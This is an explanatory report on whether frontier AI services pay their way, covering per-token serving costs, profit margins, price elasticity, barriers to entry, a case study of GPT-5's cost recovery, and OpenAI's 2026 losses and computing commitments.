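# Whether frontier AI services pay their way: prices, costs and regulatory barriers to competition

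## What it means for an AI service to pay its way

Frontier AI services are products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through which people and businesses use the most capable artificial-intelligence models. The models run in data centres on large numbers of specialised chips. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay once to develop a model and again each time somebody uses it. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to the OECD's June 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Customers cover some of the cost through subscriptions and usage charges, and advertisers have begun to contribute. Investors and the bigger firms' older businesses cover the rest.

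Many commentators think present prices are introductory and will have to rise. Judging that claim requires knowing what a request costs to serve, which other costs the price has to cover, and what would happen to customers if prices rose.

### From a request to a bill

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units a few characters long. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to find a fault in a file. The assistant sends the model 10,000 tokens, made up of the question, the file and some standing instructions, and the model writes back 2,000. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written for a frontier model, and $0.20 and $1.20 for a small, fast one. These prices are within the range that providers charged in September 2026. At the frontier prices, the request costs 5 cents for the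 tokens read and 6 cents for the tokens written. It would cost less than half a cent with the small model, which might not be able to find the fault.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies sales on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models. Besides input and output, providers there meter reasoning tokens, which some models generate to work through a problem before answering, and cached tokens, which are stored text reused across requests. Output costs more than input because a model writes its answer one token at a time but processes a prompt in a single pass. Cached text is cheapest because the computer skips most of the processing.

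Agents are models that carry out a task over many steps, sending many requests. The OECD notes that they can use orders of magnitude more tokens per task than a chat does. A customer's bill can therefore rise while the price per token falls.

The provider's cost for that request is chip time. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates this cost by multiplying the chip time each token takes by the chip's rental rate. A hypothetical chip that rents for $3.60 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second across all users produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $1. If customers use only a quarter of that output, the rent stays the same and a million tokens cost $4. Serving cost therefore depends a good deal on how busy the chips are, and an outsider can't infer it from the list price.

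### What the price has to carry

Serving, the computing that answers requests, is one cost among several. It includes requests from free users, who pay nothing, though some of them subscribe later. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, also counts staff pay, sales and marketing, and legal and office costs. It keeps research and development separate. Research includes the training run that produced the model on sale, but also failed experiments and work that will feed into later models, so there is no clear way to say how much of it belongs to any one model.

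How closely a company's revenue follows these costs depends on how it charges. Revenue from a flat subscription doesn't follow them at all. At the frontier prices above, $20 a month buys about 180 requests like the programmer's, or six a day. A subscriber who sends fifty a day gets about $165 worth of service, and light users make up the difference if there are enough of them. A usage charge follows the cost, but the customer bears the risk of a large bill. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved from a flat fee to usage charges, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on a future in which "people buy it from us on a meter". Enterprise contracts usually offer a discount in return for a promise to buy a certain volume. Advertising brings in money from people who would never subscribe, but advertisers pay for attention, and a long, expensive answer doesn't necessarily hold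 a user's attention better than a short one.

### Three questions about profit

People who argue about whether AI is profitable are often answering different questions. One is whether serving a request earns more than it costs. Another is whether a model earns back its development cost during the months when it is its maker's leading product. A third is whether the company covers everything it spends.

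A hypothetical company's leading model lasts six months before a better one displaces it. Developing the model cost $5 billion before launch. During the six months, customers pay $10 billion, and answering requests costs $6 billion, including $2 billion for free users. Over the same period, the company spends $2 billion on staff, sales and offices, and $8 billion on research for its next models.

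| Question | Money available | Costs to set against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does serving requests earn more than it costs? | $10bn revenue | $6bn serving | Yes, by $4bn |
| Does the model earn back its development? | $4bn left after serving | $5bn development | No, short by $1bn |
| Does the company cover all its spending? | $10bn revenue | $6bn serving, $2bn staff, sales and offices, $8bn research | No, short by $6bn |

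This company can truthfully claim to make money on its requests even though it loses 60 cents for every dollar it takes in.

Whether the model pays its way depends on how long it stays at the top. At the same rate of earning, it would have repaid the $5 billion after seven and a half months there. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly sales of every model version on OpenRouter to measure how long models keep their share of revenue. A frontier version's share halves within twelve weeks and falls by 96 per cent in a year. Newer models from rival firms take about four fifths of what it loses.

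This is probably close to a worst case, since buyers on OpenRouter can change model by editing one line of code, while large firms with tested systems move more slowly. Income also fell less than share because the marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of it earned only 8 per cent less than before. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the fall would have been 67 to 78 per cent if the marketplace had grown only as fast as the big developers' own revenue.

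Sevilla and colleagues report that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have argued instead that each model repays its own development, and that the company shows a loss only because the next model costs so much more. The invented company would fit that description if its model had cost $3 billion to develop. Even then, the owners couldn't simply keep the surplus. They could end the losses by ending the research, but the profit would last only until customers left.

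### Margins, cash and annualised revenue

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. It is 40 per cent for the invented company; Sevilla and colleagues give 60 to 80 per cent as typical of software firms. Gross margin leaves out research and sales costs, and it depends on how accountants classify the cost of serving free users. If they count that $2 billion as marketing instead, on the ground that a free service advertises the paid one, gross margin rises to 60 per cent but the company's overall profit or loss stays the same.

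Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including research, training and staff. Here it is minus 60 per cent. Those costs include research on products not yet on sale, so a company investing for growth and a company in trouble can report the same figure. Many firms also publish an "adjusted" margin that leaves out items such as pay in shares, which uses no cash but dilutes the existing owners.

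Free cash flow is the cash a company generates from running its business minus the cash it spends on equipment and buildings. If a company pays $6 billion for servers and writes them off over six years, its profits fall by $1 billion a year, but its free cash flow falls by the full $6 billion when it pays. This makes free cash flow hard to inflate. Its one large gap is that it excludes contracts to rent computing in future years, however binding, until the company pays the bills.

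Annualised revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. Suppose the invented company's monthly revenue doubled over twelve months, from $1 billion to $2 billion. Its annualised revenue would be $24 billion, though it took in about $17 billion over the year. The $24 billion figure fairly describes the current pace, but it is misleading when somebody compares it with a full year of past costs or assumes that customers who arrived last month will stay for twelve.

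### How far a higher price would go

The company could close its $6 billion gap by raising prices 60 per cent if customers kept buying as much as before, but they will buy less. Price elasticity is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. With an elasticity of one half, the price has to roughly double, even after allowing for the money saved by serving fewer requests. With an elasticity of one, no price is high enough, because revenue stays at $10 billion and research, staff and sales alone use up all of it.

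The break-even price is the price at which revenue equals a stated set of costs, given how customers respond to that price. The same company could cut its price by up to 40 per cent and still cover its serving costs, so a claim that AI is "sold below cost" means little unless we know which costs are included.

The limited evidence on elasticity covers the short run. Demirer and colleagues estimate values just above one, using day-to-day price differences between providers that host the same model. Customers would probably respond less if prices rose everywhere, because they could not avoid the increase by switching providers. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's traffic, describes demand as inelastic overall, with hobbyists and automated software pipelines choosing cheap models while businesses with critical tasks pay for better ones.

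Buyers can also respond to a new price by making their AI use less expensive. The ride-hailing firm Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget by April. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that by August the company had capped the length of interactive sessions, displayed the running cost on engineers' screens and kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes. It was also experimenting with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. Uber's usage rose while its bill fell, so a seller that expected customers either to pay the new price or to use less AI would have been wrong.

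### Few suppliers, and what keeps others out

A company that raises its price alone loses customers to its rivals, so its ability to raise prices depends largely on how many rivals it has. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) starts from the fact that training a model has a very large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little. If two firms each spend $5 billion on development, the one with 100 million customers needs $50 from each to recover that cost, and the one with 10 million needs $500. The bigger firm can therefore charge less than the smaller one and still make a profit. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer firms.

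Yet the market they described was crowded. Sixteen laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4 within about twenty months of its release, and many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. When companies compete by selling close substitutes, they undercut one another until the price approaches the cost of supplying one more unit, which leaves nothing for research.

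A barrier to entry keeps newcomers out of a market even when the firms already in it earn unusually high profits. Economists disagree about what qualifies. As Truth on the Market's *What Is a Barrier to Entry?* (2023) explains, economies of scale can count as a barrier under Joe Bain's definition, which looks at whether established firms can hold prices above cost. They don't count under George Stigler's definition if a newcomer has access to the same technology, because the newcomer then faces the same costs that the established firms faced. A $5 billion bill for training an AI model is a barrier only in Bain's sense, while a rule that denies chips to some developers, or requires a licence that established firms already hold, is a barrier in both senses.

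Barriers to entry can help a price rise last. If every leading company charged 50 per cent more, a firm that could cover its costs at the old price would have a reason to enter and undercut them. If barriers kept that firm out, the increase would be more likely to last, though the leading companies would also have to avoid undercutting each other, which they were doing in 2024. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, warned that leading firms might deter entry by selling below cost or by lobbying for favourable rules. Whether companies seek rules to deter entry, as the charge of regulatory capture holds, is a separate question from how the rules affect prices.

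### The case that cheap AI must end, and the case against

The pessimistic thesis combines three claims: AI services are underpriced, their prices must therefore rise, and the higher prices can last only if something restricts rivals who would otherwise undercut them. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

In March 2026, Axios's *Don't get used to cheap AI* made the first two claims by comparing AI companies with Uber, DoorDash and Amazon. Venture capital paid for cheap Uber rides and DoorDash meal deliveries, and Amazon built its customer base on low prices and free shipping, until each company had to charge enough to cover its costs and make a profit. May Habib, chief executive of the AI firm Writer, told Axios that AI companies would go public and raise prices "because they have to". Investors can wait a long time for a profit. Sevilla and colleagues count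 fourteen years of net losses at Uber, and a deficit of $32.5 billion, before its first profitable year, 2023.

The comparison is good evidence that a company can survive years of losses, but it is weaker as a forecast of prices. Every ride still needs a driver and a car, whereas the cost of producing a given answer keeps falling, as Axios says. Uber's riders also benefit when more drivers join, which makes a large network hard to compete with. Korinek and Vipra point out that a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join ChatGPT. They do think other forces could entrench a leader in AI, mainly users' inertia and the head start a laboratory gets from using its own best model to help build the next one. The article's further claim, that a laboratory effectively loses money on every complex query, is hard to reconcile with the positive margin it reports for Anthropic.

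People who reject the thesis begin with serving costs. Many hosts compete to sell the same open-weight models, and MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* argues that this competition should push prices close to the cost of producing one more token. One host charged between $0.20 and $0.36 per million tokens for models of about 70 billion parameters. Those models are well behind the frontier, so their prices are weak evidence of what a frontier model costs to serve. But Demirer and colleagues find that open models are about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark scores, and closed models still had about three quarters of the traffic on OpenRouter in December 2025. Either closed models cost far more to run than their scores suggest, or their makers already charge well above serving cost and keep their customers because those customers prefer the product. In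 the second case, prices can stay high without any rule against rivals.

On this view, cheaper serving, growing use and new income such as advertising close the gap, and prices can keep falling. The OECD's quality-adjusted index of AI prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets current pricing as a choice to put adoption ahead of short-term profit. In its model, a proprietary firm responds to a cheap open rival by cutting its mid-range prices.

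Cheaper serving widens the margin on each request, but development spending can still keep a service unprofitable. If each model costs more to develop than the last and rivals displace it as quickly as before, the money left after serving must grow as fast as development costs to keep losses from widening.

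## GPT-5: whether one model earned back its cost

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 four months later, on 11 December. Journalists have obtained unusually detailed figures on OpenAI's finances for that year, which makes GPT-5 a good test of Amodei's claim that each model earns back the cost of its own development. According to Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, Amodei made the claim in a conversation with John Collison, co-founder of the payments firm Stripe, and proposed treating every model as a separate business with its own revenue and costs.

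Working with the newsletter Exponential View, Sevilla and colleagues tested the claim in January 2026 and revised their figures in March. They found that GPT-5 earned more than it cost to serve, but probably not enough to cover the cost of the research that preceded it. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have since leaked, so we can now check much of the estimate.

### The GPT-5 bundle

OpenAI's figures cover the whole company, not single models, so Sevilla and colleagues counted everything the company sold while GPT-5 was its leading model. What they call the GPT-5 bundle includes ChatGPT subscriptions, older models such as GPT-4o, and the API, through which programmers buy tokens.

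| August to December 2025 | Estimate | How Sevilla and colleagues reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn | Steady growth from $1bn a month in July to $1.7bn in December |
| Serving | $4bn | The year's serving bill, split in proportion to revenue |
| Staff | $1bn | 40 per cent of salaries, benefits and pay in shares |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn | Spending in 2024, scaled up with revenue |
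| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2bn | Spending in 2024, multiplied by 1.6 to 2 |

The gross margin was about 30 per cent. The operating margin before research was about minus 5 per cent, so the bundle roughly broke even on its running costs. (The rounded figures in the table add up to a small profit, but the unrounded costs total $6.2 billion against revenue of $6.1 billion.) To test how much the result depended on their guesses, the researchers repeatedly drew each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range. Nine tenths of the gross margins fell between 25 and 45 per cent, and nine tenths of the operating margins fell between minus 30 and plus 10 per cent.

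The staff cost is one of the less certain estimates. Sevilla and colleagues assigned 40 per cent of pay to running the models because that used about 40 per cent of OpenAI's computing, but they admit that staff may not divide the same way. About $1 billion of the $1.2 billion staff cost is pay in shares, which uses no cash.

The revenue figure is much firmer. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that Zitron published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and the Financial Times verified. *OpenAI’s First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025) puts revenue for the first six months at about $4.3 billion. That leaves $8.8 billion for the second half, and 127 days' worth of it is $6.1 billion.

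### Free users and Microsoft

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. In January, Sevilla and colleagues counted the computing for free users as sales and marketing. In March they removed it from that category, and they also raised their estimate of serving costs based on new information. The $4 billion for serving now covers both free and paying users.

OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on serving users in 2025. About $4.5 billion of that went on paying customers, so free users accounted for 40 to 50 per cent. PitchBook (2026) estimates lower spending on free users, at about $2.9 billion for the year, which would be about a third of the total.

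OpenAI could have a margin of 70 per cent and a margin of 30 per cent at the same time, depending on whether the cost of serving free users is counted. Bergen (2025), in *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*, describes an internal "compute margin" that reached 70 per cent in October 2025, up from 52 per cent at the end of 2024. This margin counts only the cost of running models for paying users. Subtracting that cost, $4.5 billion, from the year's revenue leaves 66 per cent, close to the internal figure. Subtracting the cost of computing for free users as well leaves about 33 per cent. Of every $100 that customers paid, roughly $34 went on serving them and $33 on serving free users.

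Sevilla and colleagues also leave out a payment to Microsoft, which reportedly receives about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue under a deal signed in 2019. They treat it as a split of the proceeds between two companies, since another laboratory could run the same model without owing it. That is reasonable for judging whether models in general can be profitable. But OpenAI had to pay Microsoft about $1.2 billion over the four months, and normal accounting rules would count that as a direct cost of sales.

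The audited accounts allow a rough check on the running costs, but only for the full year. The direct cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, for a gross margin of 43 per cent, well above the 33 per cent that Sevilla and colleagues used for the year. But sales and marketing came to $5.73 billion, and their method would have given about $1 billion. OpenAI may still book much of the computing for free users as marketing. The payments to Microsoft are evidence against this, since Microsoft received half of everything OpenAI spent that year but only $0.53 billion of the marketing total. Other cloud companies may have supplied the rest of that computing, or OpenAI may have spent far more on selling than outsiders thought.

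The total is the same whichever explanation is right. Before any research spending, OpenAI's cost of revenue, sales spending and $1.57 billion of administration exceeded its revenue by $1.7 billion, a margin of minus 13 per cent. If the cost of revenue includes Microsoft's fifth of revenue, removing that share raises the margin to about 7 per cent. Both margins are within the range that Sevilla and colleagues gave.

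### Four months of research against four months of sales

The bundle's gross profit was about $2 billion. To assess whether that repaid GPT-5's development, Sevilla and colleagues counted OpenAI's research spending from 16 April 2025, when the company released its previous leading model, o3, until GPT-5's launch. They estimated this spending at about $5 billion. By this measure, GPT-5 earned back about 40% of its development cost.

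The $5 billion estimate contains two errors that roughly cancel out. Sevilla and colleagues put the year's research spending at $15 billion, including $8.3 billion for computing, and assigned 35 per cent of the total to the window. That share looks too high, because if spending grew steadily at their assumed rate of 2.3 times a year, only 29 per cent of it would fall in the window. Their annual total was too low, since the accounts show $19.18 billion. Taking 29 per cent of that gives $5.5 billion.

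The choice of window is harder to judge. Work on o1 and o3 helped produce GPT-5's reasoning abilities, and OpenAI was probably developing GPT-5.1, which is part of the bundle, after the window closed. Counting either would raise the cost. But some of the spending in the window went to products other than GPT-5 or will help later models, and excluding it would lower the cost.

GPT-5 breaks even only if the window is cut to the last five or six weeks of research before the launch, which is what $2 billion paid for at the rate OpenAI was spending that summer. Nobody develops a frontier model in six weeks. A defender of GPT-5 could instead keep the four-month window and argue that only two fifths of the spending was for GPT-5. That is less far-fetched, but the other three fifths then has to be charged to some other model.

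Counting only the final training run would give a much lower cost. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's because OpenAI was getting better returns from post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Spending had shifted to experiments and refinement, so the cost of the final run is a poor guide to what a model costs to develop.

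Amodei's test can also be applied without a window, by checking whether each year's gross profit repays the previous year's research. OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research in 2024 and made a gross profit of $5.57 billion in 2025, so it recovered only 71% of that spending. This result is more favorable to OpenAI than the GPT-5 calculation, mostly because revenue has a year to grow before the comparison. To repay the research of 2025, gross profit would have to more than triple in 2026.

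### What would have closed the gap

GPT-5 fell about $3 billion short of earning back its cost. At $2 billion every four months, it would have needed ten months as OpenAI's leading model to earn $5 billion. Alternatively, OpenAI could have made up the $3 billion within the four months by charging 50 per cent more, if customers had kept buying the same amount. Both figures depend heavily on which costs are subtracted from revenue.

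| Costs set against $6bn of revenue | Left after four months | Tenure needed to recover $5bn | Price rise needed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers only | $4bn | 5 months | 17% |
| Serving all users | $2bn | 10 months | 50% |
| Serving all users, plus Microsoft's share | $0.8bn | 25 months | 88% |
| Serving all users, plus staff, sales and offices | About zero | No tenure is long enough | 83% |

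The first row assumes that free users accounted for half of the serving costs and that OpenAI could have dropped them without losing any paying customers. Even then, GPT-5 would not have earned back its cost. In the last row, a longer tenure does not help, because a model that only just covers its running costs has nothing left to repay research. In practice it would help somewhat, since staff and marketing costs usually grow more slowly than revenue, which is why Sevilla and colleagues prefer gross margin as a guide to long-run profit.

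The price rises are minimums. With an elasticity of one half, the price would have had to roughly double to recover the $5 billion after covering the cost of serving all users. With an elasticity of one, no price would have been high enough, because revenue would have stayed at $6 billion whatever OpenAI charged and the free users would still have cost $2 billion.

OpenAI also couldn't just decide to keep GPT-5 on top for ten months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Bergen reports that Altman responded by declaring a "code red", which moved staff onto improving ChatGPT and delayed the company's advertising plans. OpenAI therefore spent more on the next model and postponed new income.

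Sevilla and colleagues end the GPT-5 bundle in December, treating GPT-5.2 as a new model because its knowledge ran to a later date and OpenAI had reportedly built it on a new architecture. GPT-5.2 could also be seen as a continuation of GPT-5, and they tried including it too. By early March 2026 it had added about $2 billion of gross profit, bringing the total to $4 billion. If it took at least two more months of research to develop, the total cost rises to over $7 billion. At February's rate of about $700 million a month, gross profit would have needed four more months to cover that cost, or eleven months in all since GPT-5's launch.

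### Estimating serving cost from outside

The calculation so far relies on leaked totals for one company. Two other ways of estimating serving cost don't need them, and both suggest that frontier APIs charge well above what it costs to produce a token.

The first is to look at what independent hosts charge for open-weight models, since competition should keep those prices close to the cost of serving. In May 2026, independent hosts charged about $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that was somewhat behind the frontier on benchmarks. The leading US laboratories charged $2 to $5 for input and $12 to $25 for output for their flagship models. (DeepSeek itself charged only $0.87 for output, under a temporary 75 per cent discount.) If the models cost about the same to run, most of the US price was margin.

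They may not cost the same to run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses only about 50 billion of them for any one token. These active parameters largely determine how much arithmetic a token takes. The US laboratories don't publish how many their models use. A frontier model could plausibly have ten or twenty times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in which case we can infer little about its running cost from the hosts' prices.

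The second method deals with this by starting from the hardware. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a model with one trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations to read a million tokens. One of Nvidia's GB200 chips can do 10¹⁶ operations a second at low precision, and perhaps 60 per cent of that in practice, so it reads the million tokens in about 330 seconds. If the chip rents for $4.30 an hour, reading them costs about $0.40, against a price of $2 to $5.

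The assumed rent of $4.30 per chip-hour is fair. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spread over five years and about 400,000 chips, that is $2.40 per chip-hour before interest and profit, which leaves the owner a comfortable return. Idle time matters more than the rent, because if the chips are busy only 38 per cent of the time, the cost of input tokens rises to about $1.05. Running the model at higher numerical precision would double that to about $2.10, which is roughly what the cheapest flagship charged for input tokens but less than half of the $5 charged at the top of the range.

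The cost of output tokens is less certain, because the chip has to read its memory again for each new token and spends much of its time waiting. Output tokens may cost 6 to 15 times as much as input tokens, or $2.40 to $6 per million before counting idle time, against a price of up to $25. With very long prompts, of around a million tokens, the cost can be as high as the price.

Serving each user faster also costs more, because the chip can serve fewer users at once. For Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters in total, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives a hardware cost of $0.06 per million tokens when each user receives 64 tokens a second, and $0.33 at 103 tokens a second. At 200 tokens a second, DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs between $1.41 and $5.92 per million tokens depending on the chip, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million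 Tokens*. Some of those figures are above the $3.48 that hosts charge for output at ordinary speeds. A model therefore has no single cost per token, since the cost varies with the speed and the chip.

The same arithmetic can be applied to a 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5, for which Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the model has 1.3 trillion active parameters, a guess based on the computing that Anthropic probably had available for training, and runs on Nvidia's newer GB300 chips at $3.30 an hour, then a million tokens cost about $0.80 for input and $12.50 for output. The margins are 92 and 75 per cent. Sevilla and colleagues note that these are far above the gross margin of around 40 per cent that Anthropic projected for the whole company in December 2025. The guess at the model's size may be wrong, and prices and hardware had changed by 2026.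 The estimate also covers only tokens sold at list price, so it leaves out free users, subscribers who use more than they pay for, discounts and idle chips.

An earlier estimate of this kind is a reason for caution. FutureSearch's *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2024) estimated that OpenAI's API took in $41.3 million in June 2024 and needed the equivalent of 12,300 Nvidia A100 chips, busy 38 per cent of the time. Renting them at $1.30 an hour each, with some savings from newer chips, cost about $10 million, for a gross margin of 75 per cent. Price cuts that August would have reduced the margin to 55 per cent.

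In August 2026 FutureSearch reviewed its own work and found that it had been badly wrong about revenue. It had expected API revenue to keep falling because prices were dropping faster than use was growing, but revenue rose six- or sevenfold in a year. FutureSearch also concluded that nobody could check the margins, because OpenAI has never published a margin for the API alone.

More usefully, FutureSearch admits that its method compared the cost of a token with the price of a token. Both fell roughly as it expected, but reasoning models began to write many more tokens for each answer, so the cost of an answer from a frontier model rose. The 30 per cent margin from the GPT-5 study covers all of OpenAI's models and includes free users, so FutureSearch is wrong to cite it as evidence that frontier models earn less than older ones.

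### If the funding stopped

The evidence on serving costs is good reason to doubt that AI services will disappear, as some commentators fear they will after AI companies run out of money, prices shoot up and demand collapses. A finished model is worth running if each request earns more than it costs to serve, whatever the model cost to develop, because that money is already spent. If debts and commitments to buy computing bankrupted its maker, someone else could buy the model cheaply and keep selling access to it.

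A single company can't live off its existing models, because rivals will release better ones and take its customers. The GPT-5 figures show how little time it would have. But this usual objection doesn't apply to the industry as a whole. If nobody can raise the money to train a better model, no current model becomes obsolete, and GPT-5 would have had its ten months and many more. Prices needn't rise either, because several companies with similar models and no new ones to pay for would be more likely to undercut one another. Hosts of open-weight models would add to the pressure to cut prices.

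Some research could continue too. A company with a gross margin of 50 per cent can pay for as much computing for research as it uses for serving, but a growing company may want more. Suppose it expects to have three times as much computing next year, will use half of that for serving, and wants to use the same amount for research now. It needs one and a half times all the computing it has today for research alone. Investors fund the shortfall, which shrinks when growth slows.

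The GPT-5 bundle wasn't at 50 per cent, though. Its $2 billion of gross profit would have paid for 40 per cent of the research OpenAI was doing before the launch, but nearly all of it had to go to staff, sales and offices first. Without outside money, OpenAI would have had to cut those costs or restrict the free service, on which it was spending up to $2 billion every four months. So users might well have kept ChatGPT at the same price but lost much of the free service.

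The argument also depends on funding stopping for every developer. Google can pay for model development with profits from its search business, which it would still have if venture investors lost interest in AI. OpenAI would then have to stop training while Google continued, and within months OpenAI's customers could switch to a better model.

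## OpenAI's losses in 2026 and the price rise that would close them

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. It would have had to slightly more than double its prices to cover its costs, if every customer had kept buying the same amount. Some customers would have left, so the necessary increase is larger. Its size also depends on which costs the prices have to cover.

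### Results for the first three quarters

OpenAI is a private company, and its results become public mainly when journalists see documents meant for investors. Two figures for its third-quarter loss have come out this way. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion, which leaves out pay in shares, while *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives $13.5 billion. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of US reporting, puts pay in shares at $2.6 billion, which accounts for the whole difference. The adjusted loss is the better guide to how much more money OpenAI needs from its customers, since pay in shares uses no cash.

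| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Adjusted operating loss | $7.0bn | $10.1bn | $10.9bn |
| Pay in shares | $2.3bn | $2.2bn | $2.6bn |
| Full operating loss | $9.3bn | $12.3bn | $13.5bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −123% | −150% | −109% |

*烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) provides the first-quarter figures, and *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) provides the full loss for the second quarter. The adjusted loss for the first quarter and the pay in shares for the second are calculated by subtraction.

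Between the second and third quarters the margin improved substantially, but the loss grew because costs, excluding share-based pay, rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

Only the first quarter of 2026 has a detailed breakdown. Cost of revenue, mostly the computing that answers requests, was $3.5 billion, and research was $8.6 billion. The gross margin was 39 per cent. 龙 treats this as an improvement, because the margin had been 33 per cent a year earlier, while 张 treats it as a decline, because the margin for 2025 as a whole was 42 per cent. Both comparisons are correct, so the margin must have risen to around 44 per cent later in 2025 and then fallen.

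OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below what the company had expected. Quarterly revenue can still rise for a while after the annualised figure stops growing. Sales grew quickly during the third quarter, so revenue for the whole quarter was $10 billion, while a pace of $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter.

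How OpenAI calculates the figure isn't entirely clear. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes a mix of current subscriptions and projected usage, but OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune. Sources also disagree about what a figure of $70 billion refers to. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, treats it as something OpenAI had promised and then missed by $20 billion in October. 虎嗅's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) describes it as the annualised revenue that OpenAI expected to reach by the end of the year. The second account fits the other numbers better. If revenue grew steadily from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December, it would be about $62 billion in November, and $50 billion is 20 per cent below that.

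### Cash and commitments

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, as The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported. In February it had expected to use $25 billion in 2026. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, attributes the increase mainly to computing contracts and hardware, including a chip of OpenAI's own design and a consumer device. OpenAI used only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so to reach $45 billion it would have to use an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the other three.

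The overshoot is smaller over two years. OpenAI has lowered its forecast for 2027, which was $57 billion, so the total for both years has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion. But the new forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple, from $35 billion to $105 billion.

杨 puts OpenAI's cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September, enough to last roughly two years at the rate it is expected to use it. But raising more has become harder. OpenAI first sought $30 billion from investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion. Borrowing is expensive because OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies. It plans to sell shares to the public in 2027.

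The computing contracts are much larger than any of these sums. Three totals are in circulation, and they measure different things:

- $665 billion is OpenAI's estimate of what it had promised to buy from cloud companies by the end of 2025, over a period running to 2030. Most of it does not appear on the balance sheet.
- About $750 billion is a later estimate of the full cost of its computing agreements to 2030.
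- $856 billion is what OpenAI planned to spend on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a July presentation that Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes. OpenAI had given investors a target of about $600 billion in February, though the two categories may not match.

Spread over five years, $750 billion is $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's annualised revenue in November. The contracts only make sense for a much bigger company, and the July presentation forecasts revenue of $350 billion in 2030. It still projects that OpenAI will use $278 billion of cash over the five years. Stan points out that this is less than the $305 billion projected in May, despite the larger computing bill, because partners are financing much of the construction.

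### Who pays OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 2 December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. Paying users made up 8.5 per cent of weekly users in the third quarter, which implies a total of between 1.1 and 1.2 billion users, more than a billion of whom pay nothing. In June, TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gave only about 50 million subscribers. That was probably an old count, since the paying share rose only slightly in the third quarter.

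OpenAI's most popular subscription has cost $20 a month since February 2023. The company has since added an $8 plan and plans at $100 to $200.

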